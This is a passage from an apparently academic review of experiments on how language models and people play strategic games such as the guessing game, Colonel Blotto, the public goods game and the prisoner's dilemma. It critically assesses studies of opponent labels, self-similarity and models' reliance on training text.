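To explain these differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes short programs and repeatedly revises the ones that score best. A program scored well if it was simple and predicted a player's next move accurately. For people and for each model, the researchers chose the simplest program that predicted moves about as well as any other. They then compared the program for people with the one for each model.

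The programs differ in how they track the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the Gemini models use a table of nine entries, which records how often each move followed each previous move. The program for GPT-5.1 uses 27 entries. The three counts are useless against a bot that usually goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, because over time it plays each move a third of the time. The table of nine shows that paper usually follows rock, so a player who notices this will play scissors after the bot plays rock and win about 90 percent of the time.

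The program for people tracks more than how often an opponent plays rock. It also records how well each of the player's own moves has worked after each combination of previous moves. Someone who learns that scissors tends to win after the bot plays rock can exploit the bot without predicting that it will play paper next. The Gemini 2.5 Pro program has a similar part, but it also considers what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. That could let it learn from every round about moves it didn't make, which may partly explain why the model learns faster.

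Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data and don't claim that people or models think this way. The program for people describes an average player, and experts might be quite different. The researchers disclose that they all worked for Google during the study, and Google makes two of the four models. The win rates don't depend on the programs, though, and they differ clearly from those of older models. In a study of a similar ten-round game, published in 2024, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

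In rock-paper-scissors, people and models both did worse against the adaptive bots, which looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. All the programs that AlphaEvolve found predict the opponent but don't account for the opponent predicting them, so they are level-1 players in the cognitive hierarchy. This limit matters more in the guessing game.

In the guessing game, every opponent may be making predictions too. If a group averaged 30 in the last round, a level-1 player names 20. If seven of eight players name 20 and the eighth expects this, she names 13 and wins.

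## How people guess when their opponents are language models

In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes paid 72 students at their university to play the guessing game against one another and then against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots. Some said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, but both chatbots had chosen 50.

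The students played in groups of three with p = 2/3 for a prize of £3, which tied winners shared. They first played six versions of the game against one another, then predicted what the other students had chosen, and then faced the chatbots. Nobody learned any results until the end, so the students had to rely on what they already believed about chatbots.

The instructions for the last game called the opponents "advanced language models", whereas those for the earlier games mentioned only anonymous participants. The word "advanced" alone could lower a guess, whether or not the opponents are language models.

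| | Against people | Against chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share choosing 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average guess, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

The fall in the average is statistically significant (p = 0.004), as is the rise in zeros (p = 0.024). The extra zeros account for nearly half of the fall, and without them the remaining difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.060). (For that last test the paper drops 20 students, though at most 14 can have chosen 0 in either game.)

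Half of the students chose a lower number against the chatbots, by 18.2 points on average, and 38 percent chose a higher one, by 7.3 points.

Even the lower average doesn't suggest that the students had a very high opinion of the chatbots. In a group of three, 23 is the best guess against two opponents who average 40. A student who ignored the effect of their own number on the average would guess 23 if they expected an average of 34.5. Only 11 of the 72 students chose 0.

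### Practice or a different opponent

The students always played the game against people first, so they had more practice by the time they faced the chatbots. Thinking about the same problem again can lower a person's guess even without feedback. Barak and Costa-Gomes could check for this effect because the order of the early games varied. In one of the four sessions, the students began with the three-player game that the researchers later compared with the chatbot game. In the other three, they played it fourth or fifth.

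Without the 18 students from the first of these sessions, the fall in the average guess shrinks from about 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer significant (p = 0.153). Of the remaining 54 students, nine chose 0 against the chatbots and three chose 0 against people, a difference that is also not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066).

Omitting 18 students made significance harder to reach, but it also lowered the estimate. Given the averages, those students must have lowered their guesses by about 12 points, almost three times as much as the others. A practice effect would produce this pattern, but so might chance in such a small group. If half of the students had played the chatbots first, the experiment could have separated the effect of practice from that of beliefs about the opponents. The increase in guesses of zero is better supported, but it depends on very few people.

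### How many able students chose 0

Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that students with high strategic ability were more likely to choose 0 against the chatbots. To count as able, a student had to meet three conditions:

- choose 0 in at least one two-player game, where it is the dominant choice
- name a winning number when shown the numbers of eight opponents
- guess no higher, in a two-player game, than the lowest number they predicted from the other students

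Twelve students met all three conditions, but the statistical test compares 17 able students with 55 others. Seventeen is the number who met the third condition alone, so the test may have used the wrong group.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many able students chose 0 against the chatbots. One percentage implies four, while the passage on students' reasons implies six. If four of the 12 able students and seven of the other 60 chose 0, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the counts were six and five, the p-value is about 0.002. The evidence that able students chose 0 more often is therefore weak or strong depending on which count is right, and checking that requires the raw data. Barak and Costa-Gomes posted the paper in May 2025 and don't appear to have published a corrected or journal version since.

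### Reasoning and cooperation

After playing the chatbots, the students explained their choices in their own words. Six of the 11 who chose 0 mentioned the chatbots' ability to reach 0, either by reasoning step by step or by drawing on their knowledge of similar tasks. Either reason should lead a student to the same choice.

Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0, so that all three players could share the prize. This surprised Barak and Costa-Gomes, because the prize is fixed at £3 and the players would split it equally if they all chose the same number, whatever it was.

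One student expected the chatbots to cooperate at least with each other. That is a better reason to choose 0. If two opponents in a group of three name the same number, the third player beats them both with any lower number, so 0 wins against any pair that agrees on a positive number and ties with a pair that agrees on 0. A student who expected ChatGPT and Claude to give the same answer therefore didn't need to predict it.

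Eleven students wrote these explanations after choosing their numbers, and they weren't paid for explaining accurately. At least 25 other students also lowered their guesses without going to 0, but the paper doesn't give their reasons. The researchers had asked students to predict other people's numbers. Asking them to predict the chatbots' numbers, which the researchers didn't do, would have measured their beliefs more directly.

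### Why the mistaken zeros still won

The researchers had collected the chatbots' numbers from ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier. The prompt described the other players only as anonymous. Claude called 50 a balance between going too high and too low, and ChatGPT justified the same number by citing the "centipede game", which is a different game. In a group of three, 50 hits the target only if the other two players average 87.5.

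Against two opponents who guess 50, a player hits the target by guessing 28.6. The students had averaged almost exactly that against one another, so they moved further from 28.6 when they adjusted to the chatbots.

The students who chose 0 greatly overrated the chatbots but still won the £3. A guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to the chatbots' guess of 50. Any whole number from 0 to 49 would have won.

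Overrating the chatbots could have cost students money if the two had given different answers. The next table shows what a student would have earned under the game's rules for the real pair of answers and for some invented pairs.

| Chatbots' numbers | Student guesses 0 | Student guesses 6 | Student guesses 17 | Student guesses 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 (actual) | £3 | £3 | £3 | £3 |
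| 20 and 40 | £0 | £0 | £3 | £0 |
| 0 and 20 | £1.50 | £3 | £0 | £0 |
| 0 and 0 | £1 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Students who repeated the experiment with newer models might face play closer to that in the bottom row. GPT-5.4 seems to name 0 against unidentified players in BehaviorBench, and 12 of Kim's 28 models usually named 0 when told that they faced other AIs. The 2024 students' belief that the models reasoned perfectly was wrong about the versions they played, but could be right about some later ones. The students knew only the names ChatGPT and Claude, and may have imagined more capable versions.

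People may also overrate AI when it only advises their opponents. In *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, Di Cagno and Lin (2025) used ChatGPT to build an adviser based on level-k theory for a four-stage beauty contest. They report that participants whose opponents had the adviser overestimated what AI could do, and so reasoned at higher levels. The effect of having the adviser varied with people's scores on the cognitive reflection test.

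### People against models in Colonel Blotto

The result was different in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presented the game as an election in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every division of the trips loses to some other division.

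Volunteers entered three tournaments in the autumn of 2025, and every entry played every other entry in its tournament. The first had 205 valid entries, all from people. The second added one entry from each of several language models. The third had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models.

People took all the top ten places in all three tournaments. In the third, they won an average of 4.63 states per match, and the models won 4.37. About half the people concentrated on five states, just enough for a majority, and most of the best entries also kept a few trips for the other states. The models more often divided their trips almost evenly. About 43 percent of the numbers they assigned to states ended in 1, probably because an even split gives each state about 11 trips.

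The title's claim that humans outperform language models doesn't apply to every model. In the third tournament, people averaged about 238 points (calculated by subtracting the models' points from the total), while entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 averaged between 268 and 294. All four models date from 2025 and have since been replaced.

People seem to have barely changed their plans when models joined. The share who concentrated on five states fell from 54.6 percent in the first tournament to 50.2 percent in the second and 48.3 percent in the third. Four of the ten best plans in the first tournament also finished in the top ten of the other two. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people base their choices mainly on the rules and treat models much like human competitors.

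That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Stable group totals can hide individuals who changed in opposite directions, and the paper doesn't report how many people submitted different plans. Everyone also made all three entries on the same form, so copying the first entry was easiest. The form included a question about whether people had changed their strategy for different opponents, and a count of the answers would help show how many did.

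### Why people adjusted in one game and hardly at all in the other

People could hold the same opinion of language models in both games and still act on it only in the guessing game. A player who expects more rational opponents in the guessing game knows to choose a lower number, but a player who expects a brilliant opponent in Colonel Blotto still doesn't know which states to favour. People's unchanged plans in Colonel Blotto therefore don't show that they think models reason as people do.

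People also had less reason to change their plans. A plan that sends 17 trips to each of five states beats an even split by five states to four. The researchers classified 27 percent of the models' entries in the third tournament as near-even splits. Anyone who predicted those entries correctly could have kept the five-state plan they were already using against people. In the second tournament, only about a tenth of the entries came from models, so even a perfect reply to them would have affected few matches.

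The opponents and their descriptions also differed. The students faced only two chatbots, which the instructions called advanced. The Blotto players faced a mixture of people and what the form called "popular modern large language models". The Blotto players also entered about a year and a half later than the students, so they may have had more experience of chatbots' mistakes.

The results may differ less than they seem to, because the clearest change in the guessing game came from the few students who switched to 0. Even if a similar share of the Blotto players rethought their plans, the group totals might have moved by only the few points observed.

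## Other games in which a model is told it faces itself, another AI or a human

The guessing game has a fixed prize, so whatever one player wins, the others lose. If a model guesses lower against AIs "like you" than against other AIs, this may reflect a higher estimate of their reasoning, but it doesn't help them. In many other games all the players can gain by cooperating, and a model that favours its own kind could show it by giving something up for them. Experiments with such games find that models play differently when a prompt says they face themselves, but the direction of the change varies between conditions, and the more recent experiments suggest that much of it isn't favouritism.

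### How the public goods game works

In a public goods game, each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the general formula. If each of N players starts with e points, a player who contributes c ends the round with

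(e − c) + αT / N

where T is the total of all contributions and α is the multiplier, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N.

Suppose two players have 10 points each and the multiplier is 1.6. Player A contributes 8 and player B contributes 2. The pool of 10 grows to 16 and each player gets 8 back. A kept 2 points and finishes with 10, while B kept 8 and finishes with 16.

Every point in the pool returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8. A player who cares only about their own points therefore does best to contribute nothing, whatever the other does. In equilibrium, neither contributes and each ends with 10 points, though each would have 16 if both contributed everything. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change this in theory, because the same argument applies to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on. In practice,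 people usually contribute a good deal at first and less in later rounds.

Exact copies are a special case here too. If two copies always contribute the same amount, each finishes with 16 points if they give everything and 10 if they give nothing. A selfish player that treats its copy's choice as linked to its own should then contribute everything. This holds even if the link is imperfect, as long as the other player matches each extra point with a probability above 25 percent, because the expected return from matching then exceeds the 0.2 points lost by contributing. But a player that treats its copy's choice as fixed still has no reason to contribute.

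### Four models told they faced themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play this two-player game for 20 rounds. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In one condition, the prompts described the opponent only as another AI agent. In the other, they falsely gave the opponent the model's own name, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o. Each player was also told to prioritise collective welfare, told to maximise its own payoff, or given only the rules, which makes nine combinations for each pair of models. Each pair played 100 games per combination in each condition.

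In Study 1, the researchers reminded the models of the opponent's identity at the start of every round and asked for reasons before each contribution. In Study 2, they rephrased the rules, dropped the reminders and asked only for a number. The table gives each model's average contribution when told it was playing against itself minus its average when told it was playing against "another AI agent", in games where both players had the same instructions. Contributions could range from 0 to 10.

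| Model | Collective, Study 1 | Collective, Study 2 | Neutral, Study 1 | Neutral, Study 2 | Selfish, Study 1 | Selfish, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2.98 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 3.25 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | 0.35 | 0.19 | −0.17 | 1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | 0.11 | −0.40 | 2.64 | −0.63 |

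In Study 1, when both players had collective instructions, all four models contributed less if told they faced themselves. When both had selfish instructions, they contributed more. The drop under collective instructions is hard to reconcile with self-preference. GPT-4o was instructed to look after the common good, yet it contributed 2.25 points less, so the supposed copy lost 1.8 points per round while GPT-4o gained only 0.45.

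The paper's text and table disagree in two places, and the figures here follow the table. Long and Teplica write that all models also contributed less under the self-label when both players were told to be selfish, but the table shows increases of 1.96 to 3.25 points. This is probably a slip, because their conclusion that selfish instructions led to more cooperation under the self-label matches the table. They describe the changes as "conserved" in Study 2, but 14 of the 36 differences (nine combinations for each of four models) changed sign, and the average size of all 36 fell from 1.8 points to 0.4.

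The average in Study 2 is also small compared with the differences between models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a version of the game in which players could join a group that rewarded or punished its members. Average contributions in that version ranged from 5.4 out of 20 for o1-mini to 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Which model is playing is a far better predictor of a contribution than the name the prompt gives its partner.

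### Why Study 1 may overstate the effect

The prompts printed in the paper's appendix may explain the increases under selfish instructions. In Study 1, the prompt for a selfish player facing "another AI agent" starts with an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The printed prompt for a selfish player facing its own name lacks this instruction, although the methods section includes it. If the printed version is the one that ran, the models may have contributed more because they weren't told to be selfish. In Study 2, both prompts include the instruction, and the large increases disappear. But Study 2 also changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing instruction caused the increases. The code is public, so readers should be able to check which prompt the models received.

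The lack of a selfish instruction can't explain why GPT-4o and Qwen3 contributed less under collective instructions. The repeated reminders might be part of the reason. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them in its reasoning, once counting seven in a row, and Long and Teplica suspect that the repetition made models wary. But such remarks appeared in only 41 of the 18,000 rounds played under the self-label, and repetition can't explain the first round, when the labels already made a difference of two or three points for every model but Llama.

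After the first round, each model was also responding to its partner, whose label had changed at the same time. Llama's results in Study 1 show a clearer pattern when sorted by Qwen3's instructions than by Llama's own. Averaged over Llama's three sets of instructions, the self-label raised Llama's contribution by 2.3 points when Qwen3 was told to be selfish and lowered it by 1.6 when Qwen3 was told to be collective. Qwen3's contributions moved in the same directions. Llama may therefore have been matching Qwen3's contributions, and the label in its own prompt may have had little effect. Changing only one player's label would have separated these two influences.

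It also isn't certain that the models recognised their own names. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 takes the name "Claude Sonnet 4" as a sign that it is playing another AI. The experiment also compares a named opponent with an unnamed one, so part of the difference may come from giving any name at all. A third condition, in which GPT-4o was truthfully told that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4, would have tested this.

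### When the opponents really were copies

For Study 3, Long and Teplica had four copies of the same model play each game, all with the same instructions, and ran 50 games per condition. Only the description of the other players changed between the two labels. With four players, each contributed point returns 0.4 points to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 points, rather than 0.2 as in the two-player game. If all four copies contribute everything, each still gets 16 points, compared with 10 if none contribute.

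With collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told it faced itself, and Llama up to 1.5 more. Qwen3 also contributed more, but only for the first five rounds. GPT-4o's differences were not significant under any instructions. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it faced itself, Llama stopped contributing earlier and gave significantly less, and Claude didn't clearly change.

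The increases under collective instructions would be expected if models preferred copies of themselves, but in the first two studies the same instructions usually led Claude and Qwen3 to give less. The wording is an unlikely cause of the difference because the prompts were close to those of Study 2, but the group size and the partners had changed. If Claude contributes slightly more at first when told it is playing itself, three other Claudes will do the same, and each then sees a larger pool and has more reason to continue. When Claude plays GPT-4o, which tends to give less under the self-label, the same process can pull contributions down. The label's direct effect is probably smaller than the differences, in either direction, that build up over 20 rounds.

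### Similar reasoning without a shared identity

A model could cooperate with itself because it favours itself or because it expects a copy to make the same choice. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They report that models cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices are correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so what had looked like self-recognition came from the expected correlation. Model families differed a good deal, and some responded in opposite ways.

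In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had models play the prisoner's dilemma and varied how similarly the two players were said to reason. The prompt gave this similarity as a percentage, without naming the other player's model or saying that it was a copy. In the game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

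Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. Six of the nine models behaved roughly this way, always defecting at 0 percent similarity, always cooperating at 100 percent, and reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. Their reasoning was mostly about their own points and how likely both players were to choose alike, and seldom about the players' combined welfare.

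Two of the remaining models show how the same belief can lead to defection. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, arguing at 100 percent that defection is the better choice for both players and so both will defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity but never above that level, and gave much the same argument. With only ten answers per setting, the exact percentages are rough, but the contrast between never and always cooperating is too large to be noise. (The ninth model, the older GPT-4o, mixed the two choices at every level.)

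The effect also weakened with more players. In a three-player public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated no more than 42 percent of the time. Only Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60 percent. The theory proposed by Kundu and colleagues predicts cooperation in both games when similarity is above one half, so most of these models cooperated less than predicted.

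The models did not distinguish well between good and poor evidence of similarity. Gemini and Claude cooperated more even when the prompt said that a high similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Rewording the score as a difference, so that "80 percent similar" became "20 percent different", made Gemma defect at every level except zero difference. Responses to the words "like you" could be just as sensitive to phrasing.

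### Groups of agents and human counterparts

Models can also favour others who share only a group label with them. The standard test with people, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel published in 1970, assigns participants to meaningless groups and asks them to divide rewards between two other people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 64 agents, all running GPT-4o mini. In the first setting, they divided the agents at random into two groups. Each agent then chose one of 13 pairs of payoffs for two other participants, and never received points from its own choice.

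In one version, column 1 gives 18 points to the first participant and 6 to the second, column 4 gives 15 and 9, and column 7 gives 12 to both. When the two participants came from different groups, the first was always from the allocator's own group, so a low column number favoured that group. In two other versions, when the allocator favoured their own group, the other group lost about twice as many points as the allocator's group gained, or about half as many. The table gives the average column chosen.

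| Cost to the other group | Both recipients from the allocator's group | One from each group of agents | One agent and one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About double the gain | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half the gain | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the equal-cost version, the agents moved from an even split to roughly 15 points for their own group and 9 for the other. They still favoured their own group, though less strongly, when this lowered the combined payoff. In the second setting, all 64 agents formed one group and the prompts described the other as entirely human. The bias disappeared, and the agents chose close to the middle column in all three versions. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that agents were less even-handed when they doubted that their counterpart was really human.

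Without any interference, agents treated people better than they treated agents in the other group, although the title suggests that they treat people as outsiders. The experiment is also an imperfect test of loyalty among AIs. Each agent's profile described it as a boarding-school pupil with a name, an age and hobbies, so the first setting compares two groups of imaginary pupils. The prompt also mentioned that an agent's own outcome depended on how others allocated points to it, which could have given it a selfish reason to favour its group, in the hope of the same in return.

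*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with labels closer to those AI systems encounter in practice. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, had to elect a leader or agree on which members to remove. The agents succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by supporting its own family. They split into camps by family only when they could see family names, and the success rate then fell from 96 to 81 percent.

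The researchers then shuffled the names, so that an agent running one model was told it belonged to another model's family. The agents formed camps according to the false names, and they also formed camps when colours replaced the names. An agent running Gemma that sides with "Qwen" because its prompt calls it Qwen is favouring whoever shares its label, rather than its own kind in any deep sense, much as people do in Tajfel's task.

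### The self-label across games

The same kind of label therefore has quite different effects in different games. The table compares these effects with what a selfish player should do against an exact copy, which depends on whether the player treats the copy's choice as linked to its own.

| Game | Best choice if linked | Best choice if separate | Observed effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Any number, since copies tie | 0 | Guesses slightly closer to 0 |
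| Public goods game | Contribute everything | Contribute nothing | Up or down, depending on instructions, partners and wording |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with stated similarity | Cooperate | Defect | More cooperation in most models, none in some |

The self-preference that Kim sees in the guessing game is a model's high opinion of itself rather than a wish to benefit its copies. A model that wants its copies to do well should contribute more to them under any instructions, but the public goods results don't show this consistently. A model that thinks highly of its copies' reasoning might either cooperate or defect, because it could expect a clever partner to see the benefit of cooperating or to see that defection is the dominant choice. Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma includes both arguments.

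Models sometimes favour their own text or their family's when they act as judges, as *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, but this bias may not carry over to games. More of the game results fit a different explanation, that a model expects the other player to reason as it does. In the guessing game, this expectation could lead a model to follow the chain of reasoning further towards 0, and in the prisoner's dilemma it could lead to either joint cooperation or joint defection. Because the explanation is compatible with movement in both directions, it is hard to refute. Asking each model to predict its partner's contribution before choosing its own would help distinguish the two explanations. If telling a model that it faces itself changes its contribution but not its prediction, favouritism becomes much more plausible.

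Any such test would need to use current models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that 25 models play competitive games in much the same way. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identical prompts, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell by a factor of 33 across generations of OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold across Google's. So even a firm finding about how GPT-4o plays against supposed copies of itself would be a poor guide to how its successors play against theirs.

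## What experiments with opponent labels cannot show

A model that names 20 against people and 0 against AIs may have predicted how each group will play. It may also have learned from its training text which number goes with which label, or be following a prompt that invites it to treat the two groups differently. Few of the experiments so far can distinguish between these explanations. Repeating them on newer models would update the results but would not show which explanation is correct.

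### A game whose answers are in the training text

People who write about the guessing game usually mention that perfectly rational players choose 0 and that ordinary people choose numbers in the twenties and thirties. A model that has learned both facts could pass Kim's test by associating 0 with the label "AI models" and the higher numbers with the label "humans".

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) used a less famous game, the 11–20 money request game that Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 requires no thought about the opponent, so it counts as level 0. The best reply to 20 is 19, which earns 39 shekels, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down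 to 11. But a player who expects the opponent to ask for 11 does best to ask for 20, so the game has no single equilibrium number for a model to memorise.

The researchers ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024 and compared them with the 108 people in the original experiment. The people typically chose 17, which is level 3. The models mostly chose 20 or 19, except for GPT-3.5, which spread its answers over all the levels, more widely than people did. Gao and colleagues contrast these results with the guessing game, where they describe models as reasoning at least as deeply as people. That contrast is less clear than they suggest, since models also came out below people in Lu's guessing-game tournament.

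They also asked each model 100 times to write out the instructions for both games. The models got the guessing game right 75 to 100 percent of the time and the 11–20 game almost never. The models probably know the guessing game much better, although a model could know a game's results without being able to recite its rules. The games also have different payoffs. In the 11–20 game, asking for 20 shekels guarantees 20 shekels, so a cautious player has a reason to choose a high number that doesn't exist in the guessing game.

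Gao and colleagues then gave the models information they had lacked. When the prompt included three worked answers, the models mostly copied the numbers in them, including numbers that people rarely choose. Access to the original paper brought GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers closer to people's, but they remained significantly different. After training on the choices and reasons of the original players, GPT-4o gave a spread of answers statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Familiarity alone can evidently make a model's play look human, and a sceptic would suspect the same explanation when a model names 22 against "humans".

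### What models can work out in unfamiliar games

Newer models don't depend on recall alone. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which published answers don't help and each depth of reasoning, up to a limit, leads to a different number. In one, five players sit in a ring and each asks for an amount from 1 to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the left-hand neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the right-hand one. Starting from 20, successive best replies are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't produce the sequence by subtracting the same amount every time.

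Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two smaller models played this game and three others. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally replied at the right depth, and their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps rather than from miscalculating a reply. When they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, though the size of the drop varied by game.

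Kim's prompts don't describe how deeply "AI models" reason, so a model has to estimate this itself. It can calculate the best reply to an estimate that it learned from a textbook.

Relying on recall may not matter for every purpose. A person who has read Nagel's paper and names 24 against students is also relying on memory, and we would call that person well informed. A remembered fact about how people play is still a belief about people. Recall is a bigger problem for Kim's claim about AIs, because the textbook player who chooses 0 is an idealised rational agent, not a language model. A model that gives the textbook answer when its opponents are labelled "AI models" may not be predicting how real AI models play.

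*General Social Agents* offers a different reply to Gao and colleagues. Manning and Horton (2025) gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched people's play in the 11–20 game. They then defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, GPT-4o assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices with these instructions as without any.

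A model can apply a given depth of reasoning to games that almost certainly weren't in its training text. But the researchers supplied the depths and fitted them to human data. GPT-4o without instructions, which is closer to the models in Kim's experiment, predicted people's choices less accurately.

### Sensitivity to settings and wording

A model's guess also depends on technical choices unrelated to the opponents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo ran the 2024 Qwen 2.5 models in 360 combinations of settings. He varied the model's size, its temperature (the randomness of its word choice), the precision of its stored parameters, whether it was trained to follow instructions, and the framing of the prompt.

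In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered at one or two numbers, while people's were spread out. The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, not a level-k number counted from 50, so the model was probably eliminating impossible targets and stopping after two rounds. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.9 when stored at four-bit precision and 44.5 at eight-bit. Teo treats this as an isolated fault, and precision made no systematic difference elsewhere. Still, a researcher who tested only the four-bit version would have wrongly concluded that the model reasoned almost perfectly.

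Raising the temperature spread a model's answers more widely around its usual one but did not add the other clusters seen in human data. Pooling different settings worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

Pooling settings did not make the models change their play during a game the way people do. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never cut its contribution in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a depth of reasoning for a type of game and don't revise it during play.

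If he is right, "a guessing game against AI models" could be just another type of game with its own stored answer. But his evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and some larger models do defect in the last round of a finite game.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's behaviour carries over between descriptions of the same problem. For each of seven economic tasks, they wrote 40 versions with identical rules and payoffs. They fitted a simple formula to some of the versions, predicting a model's choice from the numbers in the task, and applied it to a version they had left out. Their score compares this formula with one fitted directly to the omitted version. It is 0 if the two perform identically and can rise to 1.

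| Task | Average score, four models |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing game | 0.20 |
| Two-player matrix games | 0.20 |
| Public goods | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

The guessing game is therefore more robust than games about sharing, which somewhat supports Kim's choice of game. Asking the models to reason step by step barely helped in the guessing game, lowering the score by 0.01, though DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, scored 0.13. The averages come from four models that are small or old, and the score doesn't convert into points on the guessing scale.

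Replacing words with synonyms moved one of GPT-4o mini's guesses by 11 points in Alekseenko and colleagues' experiment, and most effects of the self-label shrank after Long and Teplica rephrased their public goods prompts. An average gap of 12 points between "humans" and "other AI models" has a good chance of persisting under different wording, but a gap of about one point between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" could come from Kim's choice of words.

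### Imaginary games

Kim's prompts begin "Imagine you are participating in a game". They don't mention a prize or give the number of players. They then include the phrase "Considering you're playing against humans", followed by a request to explain how the model would approach its guess strategically. This wording is close to an instruction to let the opponents influence the answer. A model that follows instructions well might therefore vary its answer by opponent, even if the opponents would not have affected its guess in a real contest.

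Kim's design partly answers this objection, because each run contained only one label. The model never saw "humans" and "AI models" side by side, so it had no contrast to exaggerate. Kim's results section calls the AI opponents "advanced", but the full prompts in his methods section do not. If the printed prompts are the ones he ran, that word can't explain the gap.

The missing group size could explain a difference of a few points at most. A model that imagined a crowd of people but only a handful of AIs would have a reason to guess slightly lower against the AIs, but not to drop from 20 to 0. With a single opponent, 0 would be the right answer, but the prompts refer to opponents in the plural.

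The lack of a prize matters less than it would with people, because a language model can't spend prize money and any prize in the prompt would be imaginary. The lack of real opponents matters more, because there are no other guesses to score the model's guess against.

### Fifty runs are not fifty players

Kim's 50 runs per prompt measure precisely how one model responds to one wording, but they don't show how it would respond to a different wording. Running the same prompt a thousand times would make the estimate more precise, but only for that wording.

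Kim's group tests treat each model as one case, which is better, but models from the same company share training data and methods. He tested 13 models from OpenAI, ten from Anthropic and five from Google. If the gaps of any two models from the same company have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for clustered data multiplies the variance of the average by about 5.75. The 28 models then provide as much information as about five independent ones, and every t value shrinks by a factor of 2.4.

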